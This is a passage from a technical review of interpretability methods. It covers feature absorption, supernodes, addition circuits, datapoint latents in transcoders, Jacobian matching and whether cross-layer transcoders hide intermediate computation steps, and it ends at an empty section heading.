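An ordinary intervention would not reveal the mistake. In the "short" example from the previous section, Shi and colleagues report that removing the word's latent lowered the score for S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Alone, this result would seem to confirm a memorised spelling. Only the control by Chanin and colleagues, which removed the S direction from the latent, ruled out that explanation.

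### How often another latent takes over

To find one circuit for a whole task, a researcher can average each latent's influence over many prompts and keep the strongest latents. Averaging can hide words that the model handles through other latents. A small case study measured how often this happens for words that start with E, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2 2B.

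The study estimated each latent's influence on 5,000 first-letter prompts by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's preference for E over the other 25 letters. On average, two latents had about ten times as much influence as any other, so a very sparse circuit would probably keep only those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", some other latent had the most influence.

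If absorption were the cause, the replacement latents should write part of the same direction as the two main latents. The study measured the cosine similarity between each replacement latent's decoder direction and those of the two main latents, and took the higher value. This value exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of the replacement cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the SAE.

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, about 22% of random directions would have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with at least one of two given latents, so the baseline is roughly what chance would produce. Absorption like that in the "short" example should give a higher cosine similarity. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction, and the main S latent had about 0.6, so their shared S component alone would contribute about 0.07.

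This is indirect evidence against simple absorption, because the study did not compare the replacement latents with a separately measured E direction. A latent could write that direction while the rest of its decoder points away from the main latents and cancels the overlap. Also, the 6% is a share of prompts while the baseline is a share of latents, so a few latents that recur on many prompts could explain the low figure.

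The replacements might instead be backup latents, which promote E when the main latents do not. The study suggested comparing encoder directions to test this, since a backup latent should respond to different inputs, but did not run the test. It also considered whether one latent could take over another's effect on the output without stopping the other from activating. The sparsity penalty gives no obvious reason for this, because it applies to activations and not to effects.

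The 20% is therefore not an absorption rate. The main latents may still have been active on those prompts, and nobody built the two-latent circuit to see how often it failed. The study used only one SAE, so it cannot show whether replacements become more common at a lower L0. But it shows that a circuit can look nearly complete on average and still omit the most influential latent on one prompt in five. This fits Chanin and colleagues' warning that describing a behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

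### Repairing splitting with supernodes

Splitting is easier to repair than absorption. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", they found three latents active on "Digital". Each responded to the word in different cases and contexts, but all three fed the same later latents. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they grouped the three into a supernode. They calculate an edge into a supernode as a weighted average over its members, with more weight on members that get more of their input from outside the group.

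Grouping the pieces into a supernode works well when they are all active on the same prompt. It is harder when different prompts activate different pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, as a general "say during" latent would be. Latents also became less general as the dictionaries grew. A researcher can still draw a "say during" supernode in every graph, but its members will differ between prompts, so the shared label is not evidence that the prompts share a mechanism. A smaller dictionary might have more general latents, but it would capture less of the computation.

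Grouping cannot restore a general latent that is inactive because of absorption. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing similar prompts to find important inactive latents, and comparing "elephant" with "eagle" could reveal the missing one. A researcher could then put the "elephant" latent in a supernode called "starts with E". This would correct the label, but the supernode would still combine the first letter with all the other information about elephants that the latent adds.

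Grouping latents into supernodes also takes a lot of judgment. Ameisen and colleagues grouped latents by the contexts that activate them, their effects on the output or their edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a latent that is more active on the word "synergy". They call the process somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. Their interventions usually change a whole supernode at once, over the range of layers that gives the largest effect, so a successful test does not confirm that each latent belongs in the group.

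With automatic methods, researchers make this judgment when they choose the rules. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* names many latents after the word on which they are most active, so it would label an absorbing latent "elephant". In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by which prompt tokens activate them and which outputs they promote. They did not test absorbing latents, but their method might group one with the general latent, since both promote "E". They still choose the number of groups by hand and note that it is unclear in advance what makes a good supernode.

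Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the latents and asked it to group them into supernodes. Grouping a full graph by hand can take one to two hours. They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs by testing whether another model could match text examples to the right supernode. The automatic groups scored 83% and the human ones 82%, where guessing would give 50%. The automatic supernodes contained 26 latents on average and the human ones only 5, so a good score does not determine which latents belong in a supernode.

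One of their rules dissolves groups named after token patterns or word prefixes. This makes sense for questions about geography, but on a spelling task it might dissolve the "starts with E" group.

### Addition as a lookup table or a helix

The same pipeline did poorly on addition. Patel and colleagues applied it to about 200 problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes it produced had labels describing an arithmetic mechanism. Most were labeled with a digit or symbol in the prompt. The supernodes still scored well for coherence, so a group of latents can be coherent without explaining how the model reaches its answer.

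Ameisen and colleagues found more structure by hand when they traced how Haiku solves 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. The second path includes what they call a lookup-table latent, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes sums that end in 5. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. The pattern was not exact, because suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92.

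Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a different kind of structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximate the residual stream at a number $a$ by a linear map of

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, making one full turn each time the number increases by $T$. Together with the linear term $a$, the circles form a generalised helix. The model can then add numbers by adding angles, without a separate entry for each pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. They add up to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5 and means a last digit of 5.

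To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations at the first number with the helix fit for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the sum with that different number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. Principal component analysis, a general-purpose summary, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of dimensions. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. Principal component analysis did better than the helix on three of five other numerical tasks, so the helix probably isn't the model's whole representation of numbers.

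In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues use this contrast as an example of how transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the geometry the model uses to represent it.

The single-prompt method cannot fully explain why Ameisen and colleagues found lookup tables rather than the full helix. A graph for a single prompt could never show the full helix, because it contains only one pair of numbers, but they also found lookup tables when they examined Haiku's latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

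Another cause is that a latent is active only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a latent takes the two numbers directly as input and is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these problems contain the same numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the latent's weighted sums add up to the same total for each pair. The latent must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither equals 5. Detecting a particular sum requires an intermediate step, which the lookup-table latents provide. This constraint applies at every L0. It also applies to ordinary MLP neurons, so the model itself may use part of the lookup table.

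Sparsity affects how many latents can describe one position on a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Haiku counts the characters in a line to decide when to break it, and found that ten latents cover counts up to 150. Usually two neighbouring latents are active at once, and their relative activations give the positions in between. If only one could be active, the ten latents could represent only ten directions. With a lower L0, a dictionary should therefore describe the curve more coarsely or need more latents to cover it. Neither this study nor the work on addition tested this by varying L0.

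### Finer pieces or a different causal claim

Two graphs differ only in level of detail if merging latents in the finer one gives the coarser one, with the same predictions for every intervention. If their predictions about the same part of the model differ, they are different causal explanations of it.

Splitting by itself usually changes only how specific the latents are. Suppose "starts with E" splits into one latent for capital E and another for lowercase e. On "elephant", the lowercase latent now has the edge of 2.0 that the original latent had, and removing that latent still removes what led the model to answer "E". The researcher has a narrower label and needs more prompts to find out how general the mechanism is, but the explanation of this prompt is the same.

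Absorption changes the predicted effect of removing the "elephant" latent. The input to "say E" stays at 2.0 in the dictionary without absorption but falls to zero in the dictionary with it. Both predictions would pass a test, because the two dictionaries' "elephant" latents write different directions despite sharing a label. Intervening on the latents therefore cannot show which explanation is right. A researcher has to remove the E direction by itself, using a probe trained on labelled words, and then remove the rest of the "elephant" latent separately.

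In the character-counting example, the latents and the curve describe the same count at different levels of detail. Gurnee and colleagues moved the model's line breaks by changing the count along the curve, and their ten latents closely reproduce that curve. They use the term "complexity tax" for the extra pieces a researcher has to follow.

For addition, nobody has shown such a close match. The helix results come from other models. Ameisen and colleagues consider their latents broadly consistent with a helix, but some important ones, such as a latent for sums that start with 95, do not fit a periodic description. Their interventions support the claim that Haiku computes the last digit partly separately from the size of the sum, but do not establish that it stores a separate answer for each pair of digits.

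## Can sparsity pressure make a dictionary invent a mechanism?

Absorption makes a dictionary assign influence to the wrong latents, but the model does use the features involved. A sparse transcoder can also learn a latent for a computation that the model never performs. Such a transcoder is not mechanistically faithful, meaning that it does not compute its output by the same steps as the original model.

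*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list in different ways. A transcoder imitates a computation, so it can produce the right vector by a different method from the model's. An SAE avoids this problem because it only describes the model's vector, and any set of readable directions that adds up to that vector is a valid description. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and would then make large errors on unusual inputs.

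The difference is limited because a transcoder has a single nonlinear step and has to match the model's real activations after it. If one sorting algorithm had to match another's memory after every step, the two would probably be the same algorithm. (CLTs have more freedom, since they can show a computation spread over several layers as one step.) Olah's toy model shows that an invented mechanism can still arise within a single step. The note is informal. Olah has low confidence in all its claims and asks readers to treat them like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

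### A layer that computes absolute values

The toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this layer with a tanh penalty learned almost exactly these two latents for each number. With an ordinary L1 penalty, they also learned duplicates, probably because the L1 penalty is the same for two latents active at 0.5 as for one active at 1.

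Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with copies of one fixed point, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots]$. The layer still computed absolute values and did nothing special with $p$. The transcoder, however, learned an additional latent that recognises $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(g\,(p \cdot x) - b)$$

where $g$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, although it is a latent and the model has no such feature.

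An attribution graph for $p$ would look complete, because one latent would account for the whole output with no error node. A reader would conclude that the layer recognises this particular combination of numbers, when it processes each number separately.

### Why memorising is sparser

The faithful solution needs three active latents on $p$, one for each nonzero number. The datapoint latent replaces all three. For example, with $g = 2$ and $b = 5$, its activation on $p$ is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, and it is zero unless the first three numbers sum to more than 2.5.

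The latents for the three separate numbers now have to stay silent on $p$, or the output would be twice as large as it should be. In Olah's experiment, the transcoder still had these latents, but training had rotated them so that $p$ no longer activated them. Suppose each has a weight of 1 on its own number and −0.6 on the other two. On $p$ this gives 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the latent is silent. With these invented weights, the two solutions compare as follows:

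| First three inputs | Correct output | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, memorising | Output, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.6, 1, 0.6 |

Memorising saves two active latents on every copy of $p$ but makes the transcoder worse on some other inputs. Let $r$ be the share of inputs that are copies of $p$, $\lambda$ the penalty for each active latent, and $C$ the average loss that memorising adds on the other inputs. Memorising then lowers the total loss if

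$$2\lambda r > C(1 - r)$$

When $r$ is small, $1 - r$ is close to 1, so the outcome depends on the product $\lambda r$. This is only a rough guide, because training can adjust the weights to make $C$ smaller. But it agrees with Olah, who varied repetition and the sparsity penalty and found that their product determined whether datapoint latents formed. Doubling the penalty therefore has about the same effect as doubling the number of copies, and a sparser dictionary starts to memorise with less repetition.

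A TopK transcoder has no sparsity penalty to reduce. In this example, it could reproduce $p$ exactly with the faithful latents if $k = 3$. With $k = 2$ it would have too few active latents to do so, and a datapoint latent would lower its error. This remains a prediction, because Olah's experiments used a penalty.

To measure memorisation, Olah takes the vector $v$ that a latent writes on $p$ and calculates

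$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(v \cdot \frac{p}{\|p\|} - \max_{j \leq 3} v_j\right)$$

A latent that writes [1, 1, 1] scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A latent that writes only the first number scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. A transcoder's memorisation is the sum of its latents' scores. Olah calls this measure crude, and it works only if the researcher already knows which point the transcoder might have memorised.

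### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The faithful and memorising solutions give the same output on $p$ but respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number in the input falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer lowers only its first output, by 0.1. The datapoint latent falls from 1 to 0.8, which lowers all three outputs by 0.2.

The Jacobian is the matrix of these reactions, with one entry for each pair of input and output. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

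$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reconstruction error on $p$ is zero, but the squared differences between the two matrices add up to 27.

Olah gives another reason to look at the Jacobian. Weights are hard to compare directly because different weights can perform the same computation. For example, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the output of a ReLU layer without biases. The Jacobian also stays the same, because it is the sum of each active neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. The Jacobian also depends on which neurons are active together.

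Jacobian matching adds the difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Training on derivatives is older. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks to match the derivatives of a target function as well as its values, and *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) used derivatives to help one network imitate another.

Computing full Jacobians would be far too expensive. For an MLP layer with 2,304 inputs and outputs, the matrix has more than five million entries for every token. Olah's cheaper version multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

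$$K\,\mathbb{E}_v \|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}v\|_2^2$$

If $v$ has length 1, the constant $K$ is the number of inputs, which is 3 in the example. A vector along [1, −1, 0] then gives an estimate of 3, and one along [1, 1, 1] gives 75. The average over all directions is 27, the correct value. Single estimates are noisy, but *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) shows for a similar estimate that the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of random vectors, and shrinks further when training averages over a batch.

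With Jacobian matching, the datapoint latent disappeared from Olah's toy transcoder. The latents for the three repeated numbers were still slightly rotated, so some of the distortion remained.

### Why a perfect match is the wrong goal

Training can also lower the Jacobian penalty without finding the right mechanism. A latent with large weights has a large effect on the Jacobian even if a very negative bias keeps its activation close to zero. With an encoder weight of 2, a decoder weight of 1 and an activation of 0.01, it changes one Jacobian entry by 2 but adds only 0.01 to the L1 penalty. This is known as gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks. The tanh penalty discourages it by penalizing weak activations more than L1 does. Olah also suggests penalizing each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder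 vector.

Superposition is a reason not to want a transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian exactly. Suppose the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for it and nine weak ones for the other features those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched the weak components would be copying interference. Olah therefore wants transcoders to match the Jacobian better but not perfectly, although this argument rests on intuition about what a real layer's Jacobian looks like.

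A low L0 limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the MLP's. Each active latent contributes one input direction and one output direction, so with 20 active latents the Jacobian has a rank of at most 20, and the transcoder cannot react to changes in any other input direction. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out this limit in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* and propose replacing the MLP with a few active linear maps, each of which can handle many directions at once. On the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, these maps matched the MLP's Jacobian much better than transcoders did at the same L0. The transcoders' match also seemed to get worse as they grew.

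A poor match in a real transcoder is therefore not enough to show that it has invented a mechanism. Part of the mismatch comes from the rank limit, and part may be harmless interference. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in late layers of Gemma 3, nearly all the agreement that exists comes from latents that resemble single neurons.

### A language model whose units are known

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model to test whether dictionaries recover a model's real units. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute to the output for a token:

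$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}x))$$

The output is therefore a sum of 8 known directions. The neurons are also much easier to interpret than usual. One, for example, responds to the lesson at the end of a story. In a description test like the one for Gemma Scope 2, where guessing would give 50%, a language model predicted the activity of 100 neurons with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

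They trained transcoders and SAEs to reproduce the third layer's MLP output, with 8,192 latents each. Recovery was the average similarity between each true neuron vector and the closest latent:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of neuron $i$ and $r_j$ that of latent $j$. Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size. The results are averages over three training runs, which hardly differed in recovery:

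| | K = 4 | K = 8 (true value) | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, output directions | 0.661 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| SAE, output directions | 0.378 | 0.464 | 0.469 |
| Transcoder, input directions | 0.493 | 0.564 | 0.593 |
| Transcoder, reconstruction error | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| SAE, reconstruction error | 6.8% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

The transcoder recovered the neurons better at every K, and also did so with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. The SAE's poor result is surprising because it could have reconstructed the output perfectly by learning the true output directions. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can learn directions that are useful only for reconstructing the output, while a transcoder has to reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs.

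K did affect how well each method recovered the neurons. Both did worst at K = 4, where the SAE scored about 19% lower than at the true K and the transcoder 7% lower. This fits the earlier evidence that a low L0 produces mixed directions, and suggests that the effect is weaker in transcoders. Doubling K to 16 did not lower either method's score, and the transcoder's input directions improved slightly. The score does not penalize extra wrong latents as long as some latent is close to each neuron, so it may miss part of the damage from a high L0.

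The transcoder at K = 8 had the right number of latents and the right number active, and it reproduced more than 99% of the layer's output, but its output directions had an average similarity of only 0.71 to the true ones. Rare neurons may explain part of the gap, because they count as much as common ones in the recovery score but contribute little to the reconstruction error. Mixing or absorption could also produce a similarity of 0.71, and Korznikov and colleagues did not look for datapoint latents. The experiment supports the claim that low error does not guarantee the right mechanism, but it does not test Olah's explanation of how a wrong one arises.

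### Repeated text in ordinary language models

The right answer is unusually easy to identify in both testbeds, because the numbers in Olah's toy model never interact and the Sparse Transformer has one neuron per unit by design. An ordinary MLP layer may spread a feature over many neurons, so we can't infer from either result how often transcoders for models with such layers are unfaithful.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used a layer closer to an ordinary one. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 7.8%. Each sparse neuron was spread over roughly 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. Training transcoders on the dense layer at several L0s would show whether transcoders can still find the original units, although the dense layer might not compute in quite the way the sparse one does. Korznikov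 and colleagues used the dense layer only to study how neurons come to respond to unrelated things.

Ordinary text does contain repetition, one of the two conditions for datapoint latents. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that public SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct more common tokens with lower error and fewer active latents. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. When they gave the SAE a separate stored vector for every token, it reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active latents.

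One would expect this pattern if dictionaries use latents to memorise frequent inputs. It is weaker evidence that they invent mechanisms, because the model does represent which token it is reading, and a latent for a common token can describe that correctly. The evidence also comes from SAEs, not transcoders.

The repetition needed for memorising in a real transcoder might be well below 5%. Memorising saved only two latents in the toy model, but if a faithful description of a common phrase takes 100 active latents, one datapoint latent could save 99. However, activations depend on all the earlier text, so exact copies of a vector are rare outside the first few tokens of a document. A latent for a common phrase would have to cover many slightly different vectors, which makes memorising less accurate.

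Even a latent that activates on only one repeated text may be faithful, because the model itself can memorise text. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found that toy networks trained on few examples represented those examples instead of the features that made them up. In a follow-up experiment in that paper, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network then represented four general features and the repeated example, instead of five general features. A transcoder for this network should therefore have a latent for that example.

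A researcher can distinguish the two cases by changing part of the repeated text and comparing the real MLP's output with the transcoder's. Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale, making the same changes to the activations of their 18-layer model and of its error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the replacement predicts the effects of a change fairly well at the next layer but poorly many layers later. These figures combine every source of error, including the frozen normalisation, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from memorised text or whether a higher L0 would reduce it.

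## Can sparsity pressure hide intermediate steps?

A datapoint latent replaces several latents in the same layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also leave out a step between layers, because its latents write to later layers as well as their own. In the Dallas example, suppose one MLP layer writes "Dallas" into the residual stream, and a later layer reads this and writes "Texas". A CLT can represent each step with its own latent, or the "Dallas" latent can also write the Texas direction directly into the later layer's output, which uses one fewer active latent. Both versions reproduce both layers' outputs, but the second version's graph has no Texas step.

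In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that common sparsity penalties push CLTs towards the second version. This resembles absorption, because one latent writes what another would have written, but here the two latents are in different layers, so the graph omits a stage of the computation.

### Why writing to another layer is cheap

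The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, $\lambda \tanh(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}\| \cdot a_i)$, depends on the length of a latent's decoder vector. A CLT latent has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the formula joins them end to end before measuring the length. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

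The sparsity penalty for writing to nine layers is therefore 3 units, not 9. The second layer adds 0.41 and the ninth only 0.17, whereas a new latent adds 1. In the Dallas example, the penalty is 2 units for two separate latents and 1.41 for the shortcut.

The tanh function makes the difference larger for strongly active latents, because it flattens out near 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are:

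| | Weakly active ($c \cdot a = 0.1$) | Strongly active ($c \cdot a = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, writing to one layer | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| One latent, writing to nine layers | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Nine latents, each writing to one layer | 0.90 | 6.85 |

A TopK CLT has no such penalty. It limits only the number of active latents, so a latent can write to extra layers without being penalized. The Cross-Layer TopK design of Zhuo and colleagues even favors latents that do this, because it ranks them by activation multiplied by the length of the joined decoder vector. A latent that writes equally to nine layers scores three times as high as one that writes to a single layer. Early latents can benefit most because they have the most later layers to write to.

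The shortcut works only if the early latent predicts what the later layer will write. A CLT latent also writes only at its own token, so it cannot replace a step that an MLP layer computes at a later token from information that attention moved there.

### A toy circuit with two steps

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

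$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 2 − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which checks whether both differences are present:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Under enough sparsity pressure, a CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced both layers perfectly with about two active latents in the first layer and none in the second. Only eight latents were ever active. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly along with the intermediate values. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) with the same total L0 kept the second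 step. Its second-layer latents read only $e$ to $h$ and were active only when the whole expression was true.

A simplified version of the shortcut shows how one layer can do this. Four latents read the inputs directly, one for each choice of signs:

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\pm} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

When $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, the latent with two plus signs gives $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ and the others give 0. If a researcher removes $e$ through $h$ from the second layer's input, the real network always outputs $i = 0$, but the shortcut circuit still gives the right answer.

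This shortcut does not lower the L0. On average, one of the neurons $e$ to $h$ is active per input, and $i$ is active on a quarter of inputs, for a total of 1.25. The four lookup latents are each active on one input in 16, so replacing $i$ with them also gives 1.25. (This count ignores the standardised outputs on which Lange and colleagues trained.) The shortcut does need more width, which the loss does not penalise. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the true circuit needs 21 neurons and the shortcut needs 1,024 lookup latents, though only one of those is active at a time. The toy model is good evidence that a CLT's loss does not protect intermediate steps, but weaker evidence that a low L0 encourages removing them. For that, a latent that is active anyway must be able to take on the later result, as in the Dallas example.

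One commenter on the study asked for inputs on which the CLT gives a wrong answer, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different. The simplified shortcut supports this reply, since it matches the true circuit for all inputs between −1 and 1 and differs only outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d, the true circuit gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT has different weights and might fail at less extreme values.

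Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the whole expression, and asked whether it then matters that the CLT does so. It matters if the researcher wants to know how this particular network reaches its answer, which is the purpose of circuit tracing.

### Early layers in real models

If CLTs move work into early latents, they should have more active latents in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues tested this by training CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and 100 million tokens, aiming for an average of 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the PLTs, the number was similar across layers. They trained the PLTs for all layers together with a summed loss, as they did for the CLT, so the difference is unlikely to come from the activations.

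Other CLTs distribute their active latents differently across layers. Cross-Layer TopK on Qwen3-8B concentrates them in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. The first few layers are an exception. Layer 3, for example, has 13.8 active latents despite its low error. Zhuo and colleagues, like Lange and colleagues, explain this by noting that early latents can write to all later layers with little drawback. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues describe CLTs in which the number of active latents generally rises through the model, then drops sharply in the last few layers.

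The peak in the first layer is not a general property of CLTs, but all three sets of results have few active latents in the last layers. Latents in earlier layers can write to later layers with little added sparsity penalty, which would explain the low counts. These counts do not show that the CLTs skip steps, because a latent that correctly represents a feature shared by many layers also reduces the number of latents needed later.

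Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2 2B on 60 prompts, a mixture of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. For each graph, they took the positive edges and calculated the share of influence on the top output that came from latents in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \leq n} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

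Here $E_\ell$ is the set of edges from latents in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. The share grew roughly linearly for the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

This measure exaggerates the difference, because it assigns each latent to the layer it reads from. A CLT latent that reads at layer 1 and writes to layers 1 to 20 counts entirely towards layer 1, even if most of its effect comes from what it writes at layer 20. Even a perfectly faithful CLT would therefore show some shift towards early layers.

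For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced this path with latents in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and removes little of interest. But in the PLT graph, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

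### Two explanations of the MIT licence

The two kinds of graph disagree most clearly on text from the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in many code files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both dictionaries.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce "sell". One promotes all forms of the word. The other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes other such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "install". The verb latents get their input directly from the verbs in the list and from latents for software and legal contexts. The "sell" latents get their input from latents that activate on the "and/or" construction and on software licences, with some direct input from the words of the licence. Lange and colleagues interpret this as general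 grammar with a small memorised correction.

The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes forms of "sell", and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in it to the general verb latents. A researcher would conclude from this graph that the model has memorised the licence.

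A test of whether the verb latents are general used 40 prompts written by a language model, 20 with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering two of these latents with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence with a similar list also moved the predictions from present-tense verbs towards forms like "publishing" and "printing".

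These tests are good evidence that the model has a direction related to verb form that affects its predictions on many texts, but weaker evidence that it needs this direction to predict "sell" in the real licence. If the factor multiplies the latents' activations, −0.7 doesn't just switch them off but also pushes the model towards the opposite verb form. Setting the activations to zero would be a cleaner test of what they contribute.

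A commenter objected that the CLT might have missed a latent in this one case. Lange replied that this is the study's point, because the loss encourages CLTs to miss such latents. But if an early latent has taken over the step, the error nodes in the late layers should be small, whereas if the CLT just failed to reconstruct the step, the error nodes should contain the missing contribution. The second possibility deserves attention because Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, and the MIT licence is one.

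Nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use a lookup table, in which case the CLT circuit would be correct and the intermediate steps in the PLT circuits would be artifacts.

### How different the two dictionaries were

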